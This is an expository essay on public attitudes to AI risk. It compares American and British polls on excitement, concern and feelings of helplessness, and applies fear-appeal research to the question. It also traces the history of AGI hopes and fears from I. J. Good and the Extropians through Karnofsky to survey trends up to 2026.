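# How the public feels about AI risk: excitement, helplessness and engagement

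## How feelings about AI risk are measured, and what counts as engagement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. People who expect either one often expect great benefits from it, and many also see an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

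Some people hold what might be called the adventure view. They welcome AGI because living through it would be thrilling or momentous, even if it is dangerous. Many more are worried, and a good number of them suspect that nothing they do will matter. Both the thrilled and the fatalistic might leave the risks to others, but finding out requires measuring what people feel and what they do. Polls measure feelings unevenly and seldom measure actions.

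### Four things that "concern" can mean

A person's attitude to AI risk has at least four parts: an emotion, such as fear or excitement; a judgement of how likely harm is; support for a policy, such as a law requiring safety tests; and action. Each can easily vary without the others. An engineer may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten without worrying about it, while her brother loses sleep over a danger he thinks is remote. Both may support the same law without ever having mentioned it to a politician.

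The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens about the first three in separate questions in the spring of 2026. On feelings, 47% ticked "concerned". On judgement, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative. On policy, 75% wanted more regulation. At least 28% of the sample therefore wanted more regulation without ticking "concerned", which is a good reason not to infer one answer from the other. None of the published questions covered whether people had done anything political about AI.

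Even careful readers of polls can treat concern about a risk as a measure of belief in it. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, writes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The September 2026 poll behind that number asked how *concerned* people were about the possibility. The inference is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but it doesn't show how large a chance people have in mind. It also misses people who think the danger is real but aren't troubled by it, which is roughly the group where one would expect to find the adventure view.

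### One feeling, four numbers

How many Americans were excited about AI in 2026? Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives 9%. YouGov's figure is 16%, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 35%. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) puts it at 48%. (The full results, in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), show 47%, apparently a matter of rounding.) All four polls took place within about three months of one another, so a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. The wordings were these:

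| Poll | Question or statement | Answers on offer | "Excited" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | How the "increased use" of AI "in daily life makes you feel" | More excited than concerned; the reverse; both in equal measure | 9% |
| YouGov, March–April | Which words describe "how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence" | Ten feelings; tick any number | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | "How excited are you about AI" | Very; somewhat; not so; not at all | 35% |
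| Verasight, June | "I'm excited about the possibilities AI brings to my life" | Strongly or somewhat agree; somewhat or strongly disagree | 48% |

Pew asked respondents to weigh their excitement against their concern. The 9% are more excited than concerned, while someone who is fairly excited but very worried belongs with the 52% who are more concerned. Another 37% chose the middle option. Taken literally, that answer means they are excited too, which would bring the excited share to at least 46%. But the middle option groups people who are both thrilled and terrified with people who feel a little of each, and it is also the natural choice for someone with no strong feeling. The format does give a clear balance of opinion, and because Pew has asked nearly the same question since 2021, readers can follow that balance over time.

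YouGov's checklist, by contrast, lets respondents select more than one feeling, and the totals imply that the average respondent ticked nearly three. However, an unticked box is only weak evidence that someone lacks that feeling. A mildly excited person who has already ticked "cautious" and "curious" may leave "excited" unticked, even though they would have said yes to a direct question.

Quinnipiac asked directly about excitement and separately about concern. It found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Since these add up to more than 100%, at least 15% must have been both, a group that Pew's first two options cannot show. Most of the excitement was mild, with 6% "very excited" and 29% "somewhat".

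Of the four, Verasight's statement most encourages a positive answer. It mentions AI's possibilities rather than just AI, it refers to the respondent's own life, and it asks for agreement, which some people give to almost any statement. Verasight's *Four in ten feel excited about AI's possibilities* (2025) reports that when the firm used the same statement with a neutral option in the summer of 2025, 40% agreed, 30% disagreed and 30% were neutral. The June 2026 poll had no neutral option, and agreement was 8 points higher and disagreement about 22 points higher. The polls were nearly a year apart, so the change can't all be attributed to the missing option, but it looks as if many people who would have chosen neutral disagreed instead. Strong agreement barely changed, from 13% to 12%.

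Most of the disagreement between the polls disappears when only the firmest answers are counted: 6% were very excited in Quinnipiac's poll and 9% in Pew's, 12% strongly agreed in Verasight's, and 16% picked "excited" from YouGov's list. Most of the gap between these results and the 48% figure comes from people who say, when asked, that they are somewhat excited about some things.

People's excitement also depends on which use of AI they are asked about. In the same Verasight survey, 61% were excited about AI's potential in scientific research and 40% about its potential in art, writing and music. None of the four headline questions is about AGI or whether people would be glad to live through its arrival. Being excited about a better cancer drug is different from holding the adventure view, so even the highest of these numbers doesn't measure how many people hold that view.

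### The words on the list

YouGov gave people a list of ten feelings, which limited how they could answer. In order of popularity, the feelings were cautious (54%), concerned (47%), sceptical (38%), curious (31%), hopeful (23%), scared (23%), impressed (21%), excited (16%), overwhelmed (14%) and indifferent (11%). More than twice as many people chose cautious as scared, so the typical worried American seems to be wary rather than frightened.

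The list has no word for helplessness. Researchers use the term "AI resignation" for the sense that AI is inevitable and that one has no power over the future it brings. "Overwhelmed" is the closest word on the list, but it suggests having too much to cope with, and someone can be calm about a future they think they can't change. "Indifferent" doesn't fit either, because resigned people may care a lot. They would probably tick "concerned" and be indistinguishable from the rest of the 47%.

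### Who is answering

Polls also differ in whom they reach. Some use a probability sample, which the pollster recruits at random from the population, and others use an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Opt-in panels are cheap, and pollsters weight the answers to match the population's age, education and so on, but weighting cannot correct every error. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

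Of the four excitement polls, Pew's and Quinnipiac's used probability samples. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and Verasight mixes random recruitment by post and text message with targeted recruitment online, so their exact percentages are a little less reliable. But sampling does not explain the spread, because Pew and Quinnipiac both recruited at random and their results still differed by 26 points. Quinnipiac's use of live telephone interviewers may account for some of that gap, but the question wording is a much more likely cause.

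For his own comparison, published in November 2026, Roser accepted only probability samples and found five recent ones, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. They did not all measure the same part of an attitude. Pew asked about a feeling, for instance, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives (55% said harm, 34% good). In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one. In all five surveys, more people answered negatively than positively. The excitement polls fit this pattern too. Even in the most positive of them, by Verasight, 48% felt excited and 61% felt anxious. The finding that worry outweighs excitement in the United States is about as secure as a polling result gets, but the size of the gap depends on how the question is worded.

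Individual answers can also shift a fair amount while the overall total stays steady. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two rounds of interviews, about four months apart, with mostly the same people. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. This suggests that people have real opinions about AI, but that many don't hold them firmly.

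### Engagement and efficacy

Engagement means doing something about an issue. Following it closely takes the least effort, while voting on it, writing to officials, donating and protesting take more. Using a chatbot every day does not count. Disengagement means not acting on an issue one knows about, so a person who has never heard of a danger is not disengaged from it. Ignorance of AI as a subject is now fairly rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 76% of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI.

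People can disengage from AI risk for very different reasons. Some are too enthusiastic about AI to worry, some trust engineers or the government to handle it, some think it is too late to act, and some find the subject so unpleasant that they avoid thinking about it. Counting letters to Congress, or surveying people only about whether they have acted, does not show which reason applies. Anyone who wanted to increase engagement would need quite different approaches depending on the reason.

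Support for a policy is a poor measure of action, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, but it can help us understand excitement. In the Verasight survey, 89% wanted AI companies to publish the results of their safety tests and 11% were opposed. Even if every opponent was excited about AI, about three quarters of the excited people must have been in favour. People can evidently be excited about AI and still want rules for it. The survey did not measure whether they would do anything to get those rules.

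Efficacy, the belief that action would work, may explain much of the gap between wanting to act and acting. Personal efficacy is that belief about one's own action, and collective efficacy is the same belief about a group's. A voter can think her own letter is useless and still think that fifty thousand letters would sway a senator. Health psychologists distinguish "self-efficacy", the belief that one can carry out an action, from "response efficacy", the belief that the action would avert the danger. Almost anyone can write to a legislator, so the usual obstacle in politics is low response efficacy, or doubt that the action would make any difference.

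American polls on AI rarely ask whether people feel they can influence how it develops. One question in the trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026) comes close. In March 2026, only 5% thought AI development was being led by people or organisations representing their interests, 47% thought the opposite, and 46% did not know enough to say. Verasight found that 51% felt confident they could keep up with the changes AI brings, but people could be confident of adapting while feeling resigned to a future that others have chosen.

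### Fear with and without a remedy

The best-known theory of how fear and efficacy combine is the extended parallel process model. Witte (1992) set it out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why frightening health messages, such as those about smoking, cancer and HIV, sometimes fail.

According to the model, people who meet a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it and whether that would work. People who think they can act effectively try to control the danger by looking for information, making plans and taking the recommended step. The others control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. Witte argues that fear by itself pushes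 people towards rejection, and that when people accept a message, it is because of what they think about the threat and the remedy. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the same model to environmental risks.

The evidence supports part of this model. Reviewers pool the experiments and report *d*, the difference in attitudes, intentions or behaviour between people who saw the more frightening message and people who did not, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), an early review, supported the model. It found that messages combining strong fear with a strong remedy changed behaviour most, while those combining strong fear with a weak remedy produced the most defensiveness.

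*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) had far more data, with 248 samples and over 27,000 people. It distinguishes a strong version of the efficacy claim, that frightening messages without a remedy backfire, from a weak version, that they only work less well. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29. The effect was probably between 0.31 and 0.55 with a statement about efficacy, and between 0.13 and 0.29 without one. Since the effect without one was smaller but still positive, the results support the weak version over the strong one. Raising the level of fear from moderate to high made no detectable difference, though only 21 samples tested this.

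*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) compared two kinds of efficacy information across 158 comparisons. Telling people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) made frightening messages more persuasive, but telling them that they were capable of doing it (self-efficacy) had no reliable added effect. Bigsby and Albarracín found this surprising because the theory calls for both. The evidence for this difference is limited, since only one experiment in their collection varied the two kinds of information independently.

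All this research is weakest at measuring behaviour, because many experiments record only what people say they intend to do. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, the frightening version of a flipchart did not increase uptake of the tetanus vaccine.

For AI, then, the model is still a hypothesis. The experiments mostly concern health, and they pair a personal danger with a personal remedy, such as a vaccination or a condom. The loss of human control over the future has no comparable personal remedy. Remedies for AI risk are mostly collective, whereas the theory is about individuals weighing up what they can do for themselves. The closest comparison in the reviews is probably environmental messages, where Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06, the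 lowest of their ten topics, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues saw no clear differences by topic, however, so this gap is only tentative evidence.

Some researchers have begun to apply the model to AI. The questionnaire in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures perceived threat rather than fear, on the grounds that fear arises only when someone sees a threat and no way of coping with it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines whether the difference between risk information and efficacy information matters for the warnings chatbots give when people ask about their health. These users can at least check the answer elsewhere, which makes health warnings an easier case than existential risk.

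If the weak version holds for AI, warnings of extinction that offer no remedy should move people a little, and warnings that offer a believable one should move them more. The health research gives no reason to expect warnings without a remedy to make people give up. Witte's theory makes no clear prediction about what someone will do if they judge AGI to be deadly and find it thrilling, because they have recognised the threat without feeling the fear that is supposed to drive the search for a remedy.

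## Before ChatGPT: early hopes, early fears and the first surveys

The statistician I. J. Good once hoped that superhuman machines would save humanity, but by the end of his life he suspected they would destroy it. During the Second World War he worked with the mathematician Alan Turing on breaking German codes, and helped build and run some of the first electronic computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

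He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and each new machine could design a better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

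People usually leave out the second half of Good's sentence. As the documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, it adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had no method of control to offer and hoped the machine would supply one. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already said that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he added that even helpful machines would cause problems, such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once their robots did the work.

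In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote a short autobiography in the third person to go with an award. He quoted his opening sentence from 1965 and said he now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Barrat later got a copy of the autobiography from Good's assistant.

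Good does not withdraw his argument for an intelligence explosion in that passage. He seems to have lost his sense of collective efficacy, the confidence that people could act together to steer the explosion, more than he changed his view of machines.

People feared thinking machines before Good changed his mind. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). A blog article from Oxford University Press (2018) collects newspaper reactions to Turing's first computers. Reporters found one of the computers nearly as frightening as the atom bomb, and predicted that thinking machines would make essential workers redundant and perhaps drive humanity extinct.

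### The people who wanted to get there first

In the 1990s, much of the serious discussion of an intelligence explosion took place by email. Many of the participants were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities, and one of their main forums was a mailing list called Extropians. They often called the intelligence explosion the Singularity, a word the novelist Vernor Vinge had used for the point at which the future stops being predictable.

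Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. As a teenager he read Vinge's sentence about the Singularity in a library book, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled his reaction: "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he told the Extropians about a web page on which he gave humanity an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He held this accelerationist position, that people should develop AI as fast as they can, long before it had a following.

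A reader named Tim Freeman objected, and Yudkowsky posted their exchange to the list as *Interim purpose* (1996). Freeman also wanted the Singularity, but he thought the goal should be to maximise the chance of reaching it, not to reach it as early as possible. He argued that the suffering caused by a delay was small compared with what everyone would lose if it never came. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last long enough for a slower one. He was more certain that the resulting superhuman minds would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day. When Freeman doubted that anyone knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, Yudkowsky told him not to worry.

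Freeman feared irrelevance, not extermination, and saw "no important difference between being irrelevant and being dead". He was interested in cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and he worried that he would wake up among minds so advanced that he had nothing to contribute.

Yudkowsky soon began to organise, launching a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in 1999. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described the Extropians list as the new list's parent and reported a complaint that people there spent too little time on what to do now. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Another offshoot, the SL4 list, continued the discussion in the following years.

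Yudkowsky then gave up his assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also have good values. Without it, the fastest route to superhuman AI looked like a route to disaster. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates this change to roughly 2000 to 2003. His institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also changed its purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes its aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar shift. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was studying existential risks by 2001.

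This history fits poorly with the claim that treating AGI as an adventure makes people less likely to act on its risks. Yudkowsky was complacent about the danger when he was first excited about AGI, but his excitement never made him passive, and by the time he recognized the danger he already had an institute and an audience. A few unusual people on a mailing list are weak evidence about the public, though, and we remember Yudkowsky partly because he changed course. Many other enthusiasts may never have reconsidered the risks.

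Andrew Lias (2000), a member of the list, was less inclined to act, though he wrote that October that the approach of a Singularity "scares the hell out of me". He would probably have lobbied for a workable way to prevent or safely delay it, but he wasn't convinced that one existed. He planned to adopt mental enhancement early and hope for the best. In terms of Witte's model, he saw a serious threat but doubted that any political response would work, so he looked for a way to adapt personally. His post shows much of what researchers now call AI resignation.

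### Why each hope comes with a fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, looked for a pattern in such hopes and fears across some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In a 2019 article, they argued that English-language Western stories about AI contain four main hopes, each with a matching fear. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) summarises the scheme.

People hope for *immortality*, or at least much longer and healthier lives, and fear *inhumanity*, changing themselves so much to stay alive that they lose their identity. They hope for *ease*, with machines doing the drudgery, and fear *obsolescence*, with machines doing the work that gave them an income and a place in society. They hope to spend their free time on *gratification*, including perfect companions, and fear *alienation*, because people might come to prefer the machines to one another. They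 hope for *dominance*, the military power to protect these gains, and fear an *uprising* in which the machines use that power against them.

Cave and Dihal argue that the conditions needed to fulfil a hope for AI also make the corresponding bad future possible. According to a summary of a lecture by Dihal, one reason is that a machine needs humanlike qualities to do what we hope for, and those qualities would also let it choose not to.

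Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" shows how machines can make people obsolete by making life easier, even if the machines never refuse an order. Underhill sells household robots in a small town, where a rival arrives with a far better product. The new humanoids have one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They work for free and do everything well. They soon replace the town's police officers and bank tellers, and Underhill's business fails.

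The humanoids first put people out of work, then apply their directive to the rest of life. Nearly any activity carries some risk of injury, so they forbid it or do it themselves. They also treat unhappiness as a harm, and operate on the brains of people who can't be content. Their inventor, who built them after a war had ruined his planet, tries to destroy the system that controls them and fails. They operate on him as well, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded and pretend to be happy.

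The humanoids never malfunction. People hoped for machines that would take over their tasks and keep them safe, and the humanoids do both completely. Williamson wrote the story soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Wikipedia's article on *With Folded Hands* quotes his concern that well-meant inventions might be disastrous in the long run.

Some of the examples don't fit the scheme neatly, though. Williamson's humanoids end up ruling humanity, which looks like an uprising without disobedience. Freeman hoped for immortality and feared obsolescence, which belong to different pairs, and Good thought the end of disease would lead to overpopulation, which isn't one of the four fears. These exceptions weaken the exact pairs more than the general point, which is that expecting AI to be powerful enough to abolish disease or work is a reason for both excitement and fear.

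### What the British public made of the eight stories

Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to survey 1,078 people from a commercial online panel about these ideas, weighting the answers to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the main questions. These respondents saw all eight ideas in random order, without the labels "hope" and "fear", and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). They also rated, on a similar scale, how likely each was to come true. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

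| Idea | What respondents read, in brief | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Better medicine could let us live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhancement makes us more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Machines replace the need for humans in work and social life | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
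| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to people's | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

(The paper also reports average scores, but some fit these shares badly. The average for immortality is 7, when the highest the percentages allow is 6.9.)

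Only ease and immortality excited more people than they concerned, and the gap for immortality was small. Respondents were more worried than excited about the perfect friend and the stronger military, both of which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. Four of the ideas struck more people as likely than unlikely, and three of those (dominance, obsolescence and uprising) worried them.

Cave and colleagues think the results partly support their pairs. People had heard of the two halves of each pair about equally often (55% for obsolescence and 53% for ease, for example), though the gap was wider between uprising (44%) and dominance (30%). The researchers also suggest that many respondents saw the downside behind a cheerful description. That may be true of the perfect friend, but smarter weapons can frighten people who have never imagined a revolt by machines, and the researchers themselves note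 that respondents might not identify with "their" military. The scale also detects mixed feelings poorly because, like Pew's question, it makes excitement and concern opposites.

The 7% who were excited about computers becoming more powerful than us come closest in this survey to holding the adventure view. The match is imperfect because the statement mentions no danger and some of them may have pictured a very capable servant.

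### "Who is going to ask me?"

The survey also found that 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they felt able to influence how AI develops. Those who disagreed could explain why in their own words. About 30% of the explanations mentioned a lack of technical expertise, and a similar share mentioned that nobody wanted their views. "Who is going to ask me?" wrote one respondent. Some older people thought nobody would listen to them because of their age. Others, of all ages, believed that technology would advance whatever anyone did, and some blamed companies or the government. One respondent thought governments "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

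Feeling powerless about AI was widespread in Britain years before ChatGPT, but it is hard to say how much of that feeling was specific to AI. The researchers didn't ask the same question about nuclear power or taxes, where most people would presumably feel powerless too, and one respondent wondered how the average person could influence the future at all. The question also covered only people's individual influence. One respondent who felt powerless alone thought consumers might have some influence together if they chose their AI products carefully.

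In the survey, people's sense of influence was unrelated to which of the eight ideas they had heard of. This gives little reason to think that stories about robot uprisings had taught people to feel helpless. It doesn't rule that out, though, because hearing a story is different from believing it.

### American expectations in 2018

The British questions covered AI in general. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, asked 2,000 American adults from YouGov's panel about high-level machine intelligence, which is much closer to AGI. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The center's *Executive summary* gives the main results, and the chapter *High-level machine intelligence* gives more detail.

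Opinion on building high-level machine intelligence was divided, with 31% in favour, 27% against and most of the rest neutral. About a quarter (26%) expected its long-run effect on humanity to be good, including 5% who chose "extremely good". Another 34% expected it to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%. AI researchers in an earlier survey, which used a stricter definition, had given it a 50% chance by 2061. The public's estimate now looks more accurate than the researchers', although some people who answer "about 50%" may only mean that they don't know.

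We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how common the adventure view was. Since 31% supported development and only 26% expected a good outcome, at least about 5% must have supported it without expecting it to turn out well. Some of them may have found the prospect thrilling. Others may have been unsure, thought the effects would cancel out, or wanted America to get there before China. Support generally rose with expected outcome (the correlation was 0.69), so few Americans seem to have wanted high-level machine intelligence while thinking it would be bad for humanity.

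Support was higher among people who somewhat resembled the Extropians. It was 45% among those with computer science or programming experience and 23% among those without, and 39% among men and 25% among women. The Center for the Governance of AI notes that this gap between men and women is hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI.

Zhang and Dafoe also ran an early experiment on framing. Showing some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity before asking about military AI and cooperation with China did not change their answers. Information about the risks of a US-China arms race slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. Perhaps people respond more to a risk that bears directly on the policy in question, though one small effect is weak evidence for this.

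### Karnofsky's third mood

In September 2021, a little over a year before ChatGPT, Holden Karnofsky published an essay titled *Call to Vigilance*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funded work on AI risk. The essay ended a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of transformative AI, and it discussed how people ought to feel about that. Karnofsky put the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 at more than 10%, and by 2060 at about 50%.

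Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" rather than "excitement and motion" or "fear and avoidance". He thought it makes sense to cheer and get going when someone tells you that your idea could become a billion-dollar company, but that the appropriate reaction to hearing that this could be the most important century is to feel slightly sick and sit down to think.

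Karnofsky didn't end his series with the usual call to action because he didn't know what to call for. A few actions looked robustly good, but he couldn't tell whether many others would help or do harm. So he asked readers to take those few and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. They could learn about AI or relevant areas of policy, move their careers in a useful direction and get to know others with the same concerns. They could also fill in a form describing their skills, so that people with jobs to offer could find them.

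Karnofsky's pairing of fear with avoidance is close to what Witte's model predicts when people see a serious threat and no remedy. He had no remedy to offer, but preparation is something readers can start now. This advice is much more useful to a student choosing a career than to the British respondent who asked "Who is going to ask me?" Vigilance is also hard to tell apart from disengagement, since a person waiting for the right moment to act and a person who has lost interest may both be doing nothing. Karnofsky didn't explain how readers would know when to act.

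He argued against excitement because he feared it would make people rush into something harmful, which differs from the claim that excitement makes people passive. Yudkowsky's enthusiasm in 1996 fits this worry well, because he was trying to bring about, as quickly as he could, the event he would later try to make safe.

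## Concern overtakes excitement, 2022 to early 2026

In December 2022, 38% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has stayed within two points of that ever since. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the whole series:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
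|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points over the five years, 14 of them in the eight months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those eight months, the excited group shrank by five points, after losing three the year before, and the middle group shrank by ten. The middle group includes people with no strong feelings, so much of the jump may have come from people forming their first real opinion of AI, and less from enthusiasts changing their minds than the headline figure suggests.

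### The jump and the plateau

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before Pew's December survey, so few respondents can have used it much. Over the next six months, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems, and the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 33,700 people signed the open letter. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it was too slow.

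Nervousness about AI also rose far outside the United States, which gives some reason to doubt that the warnings caused the rise in Pew's series. The polling firm Ipsos runs a yearly international survey, the AI Monitor. Its results appear in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a compilation of AI data from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous was 39% in the survey published in 2022, which Ipsos carried out in late 2021. It was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The jump and plateau are almost the same as in Pew's series, although the set of countries Ipsos surveyed changed a little from year to year.

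A purely American cause therefore looks unlikely. ChatGPT is the best candidate for the cause, because it was available in much of the world and showed people a machine doing things they had thought only humans could do. The warnings were partly a reaction to ChatGPT and also made news abroad, so neither survey can separate their effect from ChatGPT's. Bad experiences with chatbots are a weaker explanation, because people who use AI feel better about it than people who don't.

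The plateau in Pew's numbers between 2023 and 2026 is harder to explain, because AI improved enormously in that time and many more people used it. Perhaps growing familiarity reassured some people while news about jobs and deepfakes alarmed others. Concern may also have deepened without changing Pew's results, since someone who was uneasy in 2023 and furious in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* offers some evidence of this, with the share of Americans who were angry about AI rising from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

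### Who is excited

The most detailed recent description of AI enthusiasts comes from a British study, *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026). It analysed a survey that the research firm Diffusion designed with a partner. YouGov carried out the survey in December 2025 with 2,911 adults from an online panel. Of these, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. The concerned also felt more strongly. Among them, 55% were "much more" concerned than excited, while 32% of the excited were "much more" excited than concerned.

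Men were about twice as likely as women to be excited (25% against 13%). Excitement was also more common among graduates than among people who left school early (25% against 15%), in large cities than in rural areas (30% against 14%), and among ethnic minority respondents than among white British respondents (30% against 17%). Parents of children under 18 were more excited than other people, and slightly less worried about the threat to children. Stone suggests this is because they see their own children using AI productively.

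The largest gap was between people who had used AI tools (31% excited) and those who had not (11%). These figures don't match the survey's other results. If 60% of adults have used AI, as the survey also found, the overall share would be 23%, not 19%. One of the numbers may describe a narrower group, such as regular users, but the direction of the gap fits the American data. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 9% of non-users.

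These surveys can't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who already like AI choose to use it, because nobody assigned the respondents to use chatbots. If use alone were enough to make people like AI, though, concern should have fallen as chatbots spread since 2023.

### Six British mindsets

Stone also sorted the public into six groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who answer many questions similarly. The questions covered concern, excitement, trust, the pace of change and who stands to gain. The approach follows Yale University's long-running *Six Americas* research on climate change. The method can produce almost any number of groups, so Stone chose six partly for statistical fit and partly because the groups were easy to interpret.

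| Mindset | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned | Trust government to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% | 41% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% | 38% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% | 10% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% | not given |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% | 3% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% | not given |

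The Market Optimists are the only group in which a majority is excited (58%), and the only one in which most people think AI is developing at about the right pace. Two thirds of them are men, and they are more likely than average to work in technology. Hopeful Regulators use AI just as much and often work in the same industry, but they are almost evenly split between excitement (42%) and concern, and they want the state to take charge.

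Pragmatic Sceptics are also heavy users of AI, and they are the most middle-class group. Most think AI is moving too fast, and few trust the government to control it. Alarmed Populists are older and more often women, and fewer than 1% are excited about AI.

The Uncertain Middle have no settled view, and a quarter of them don't know whether they are excited or concerned. Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest group, are mostly over 55. Few have tried AI, and they worry about it without giving it much thought. A retired man in one of the accompanying focus groups said he was "glad I'm the age I am now".

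These groups differ in concern because Stone used concern to define them. But in each of the groups in the first three rows, more than 80% have used AI, while the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81%. People who have used AI can evidently still disagree widely about where it is going.

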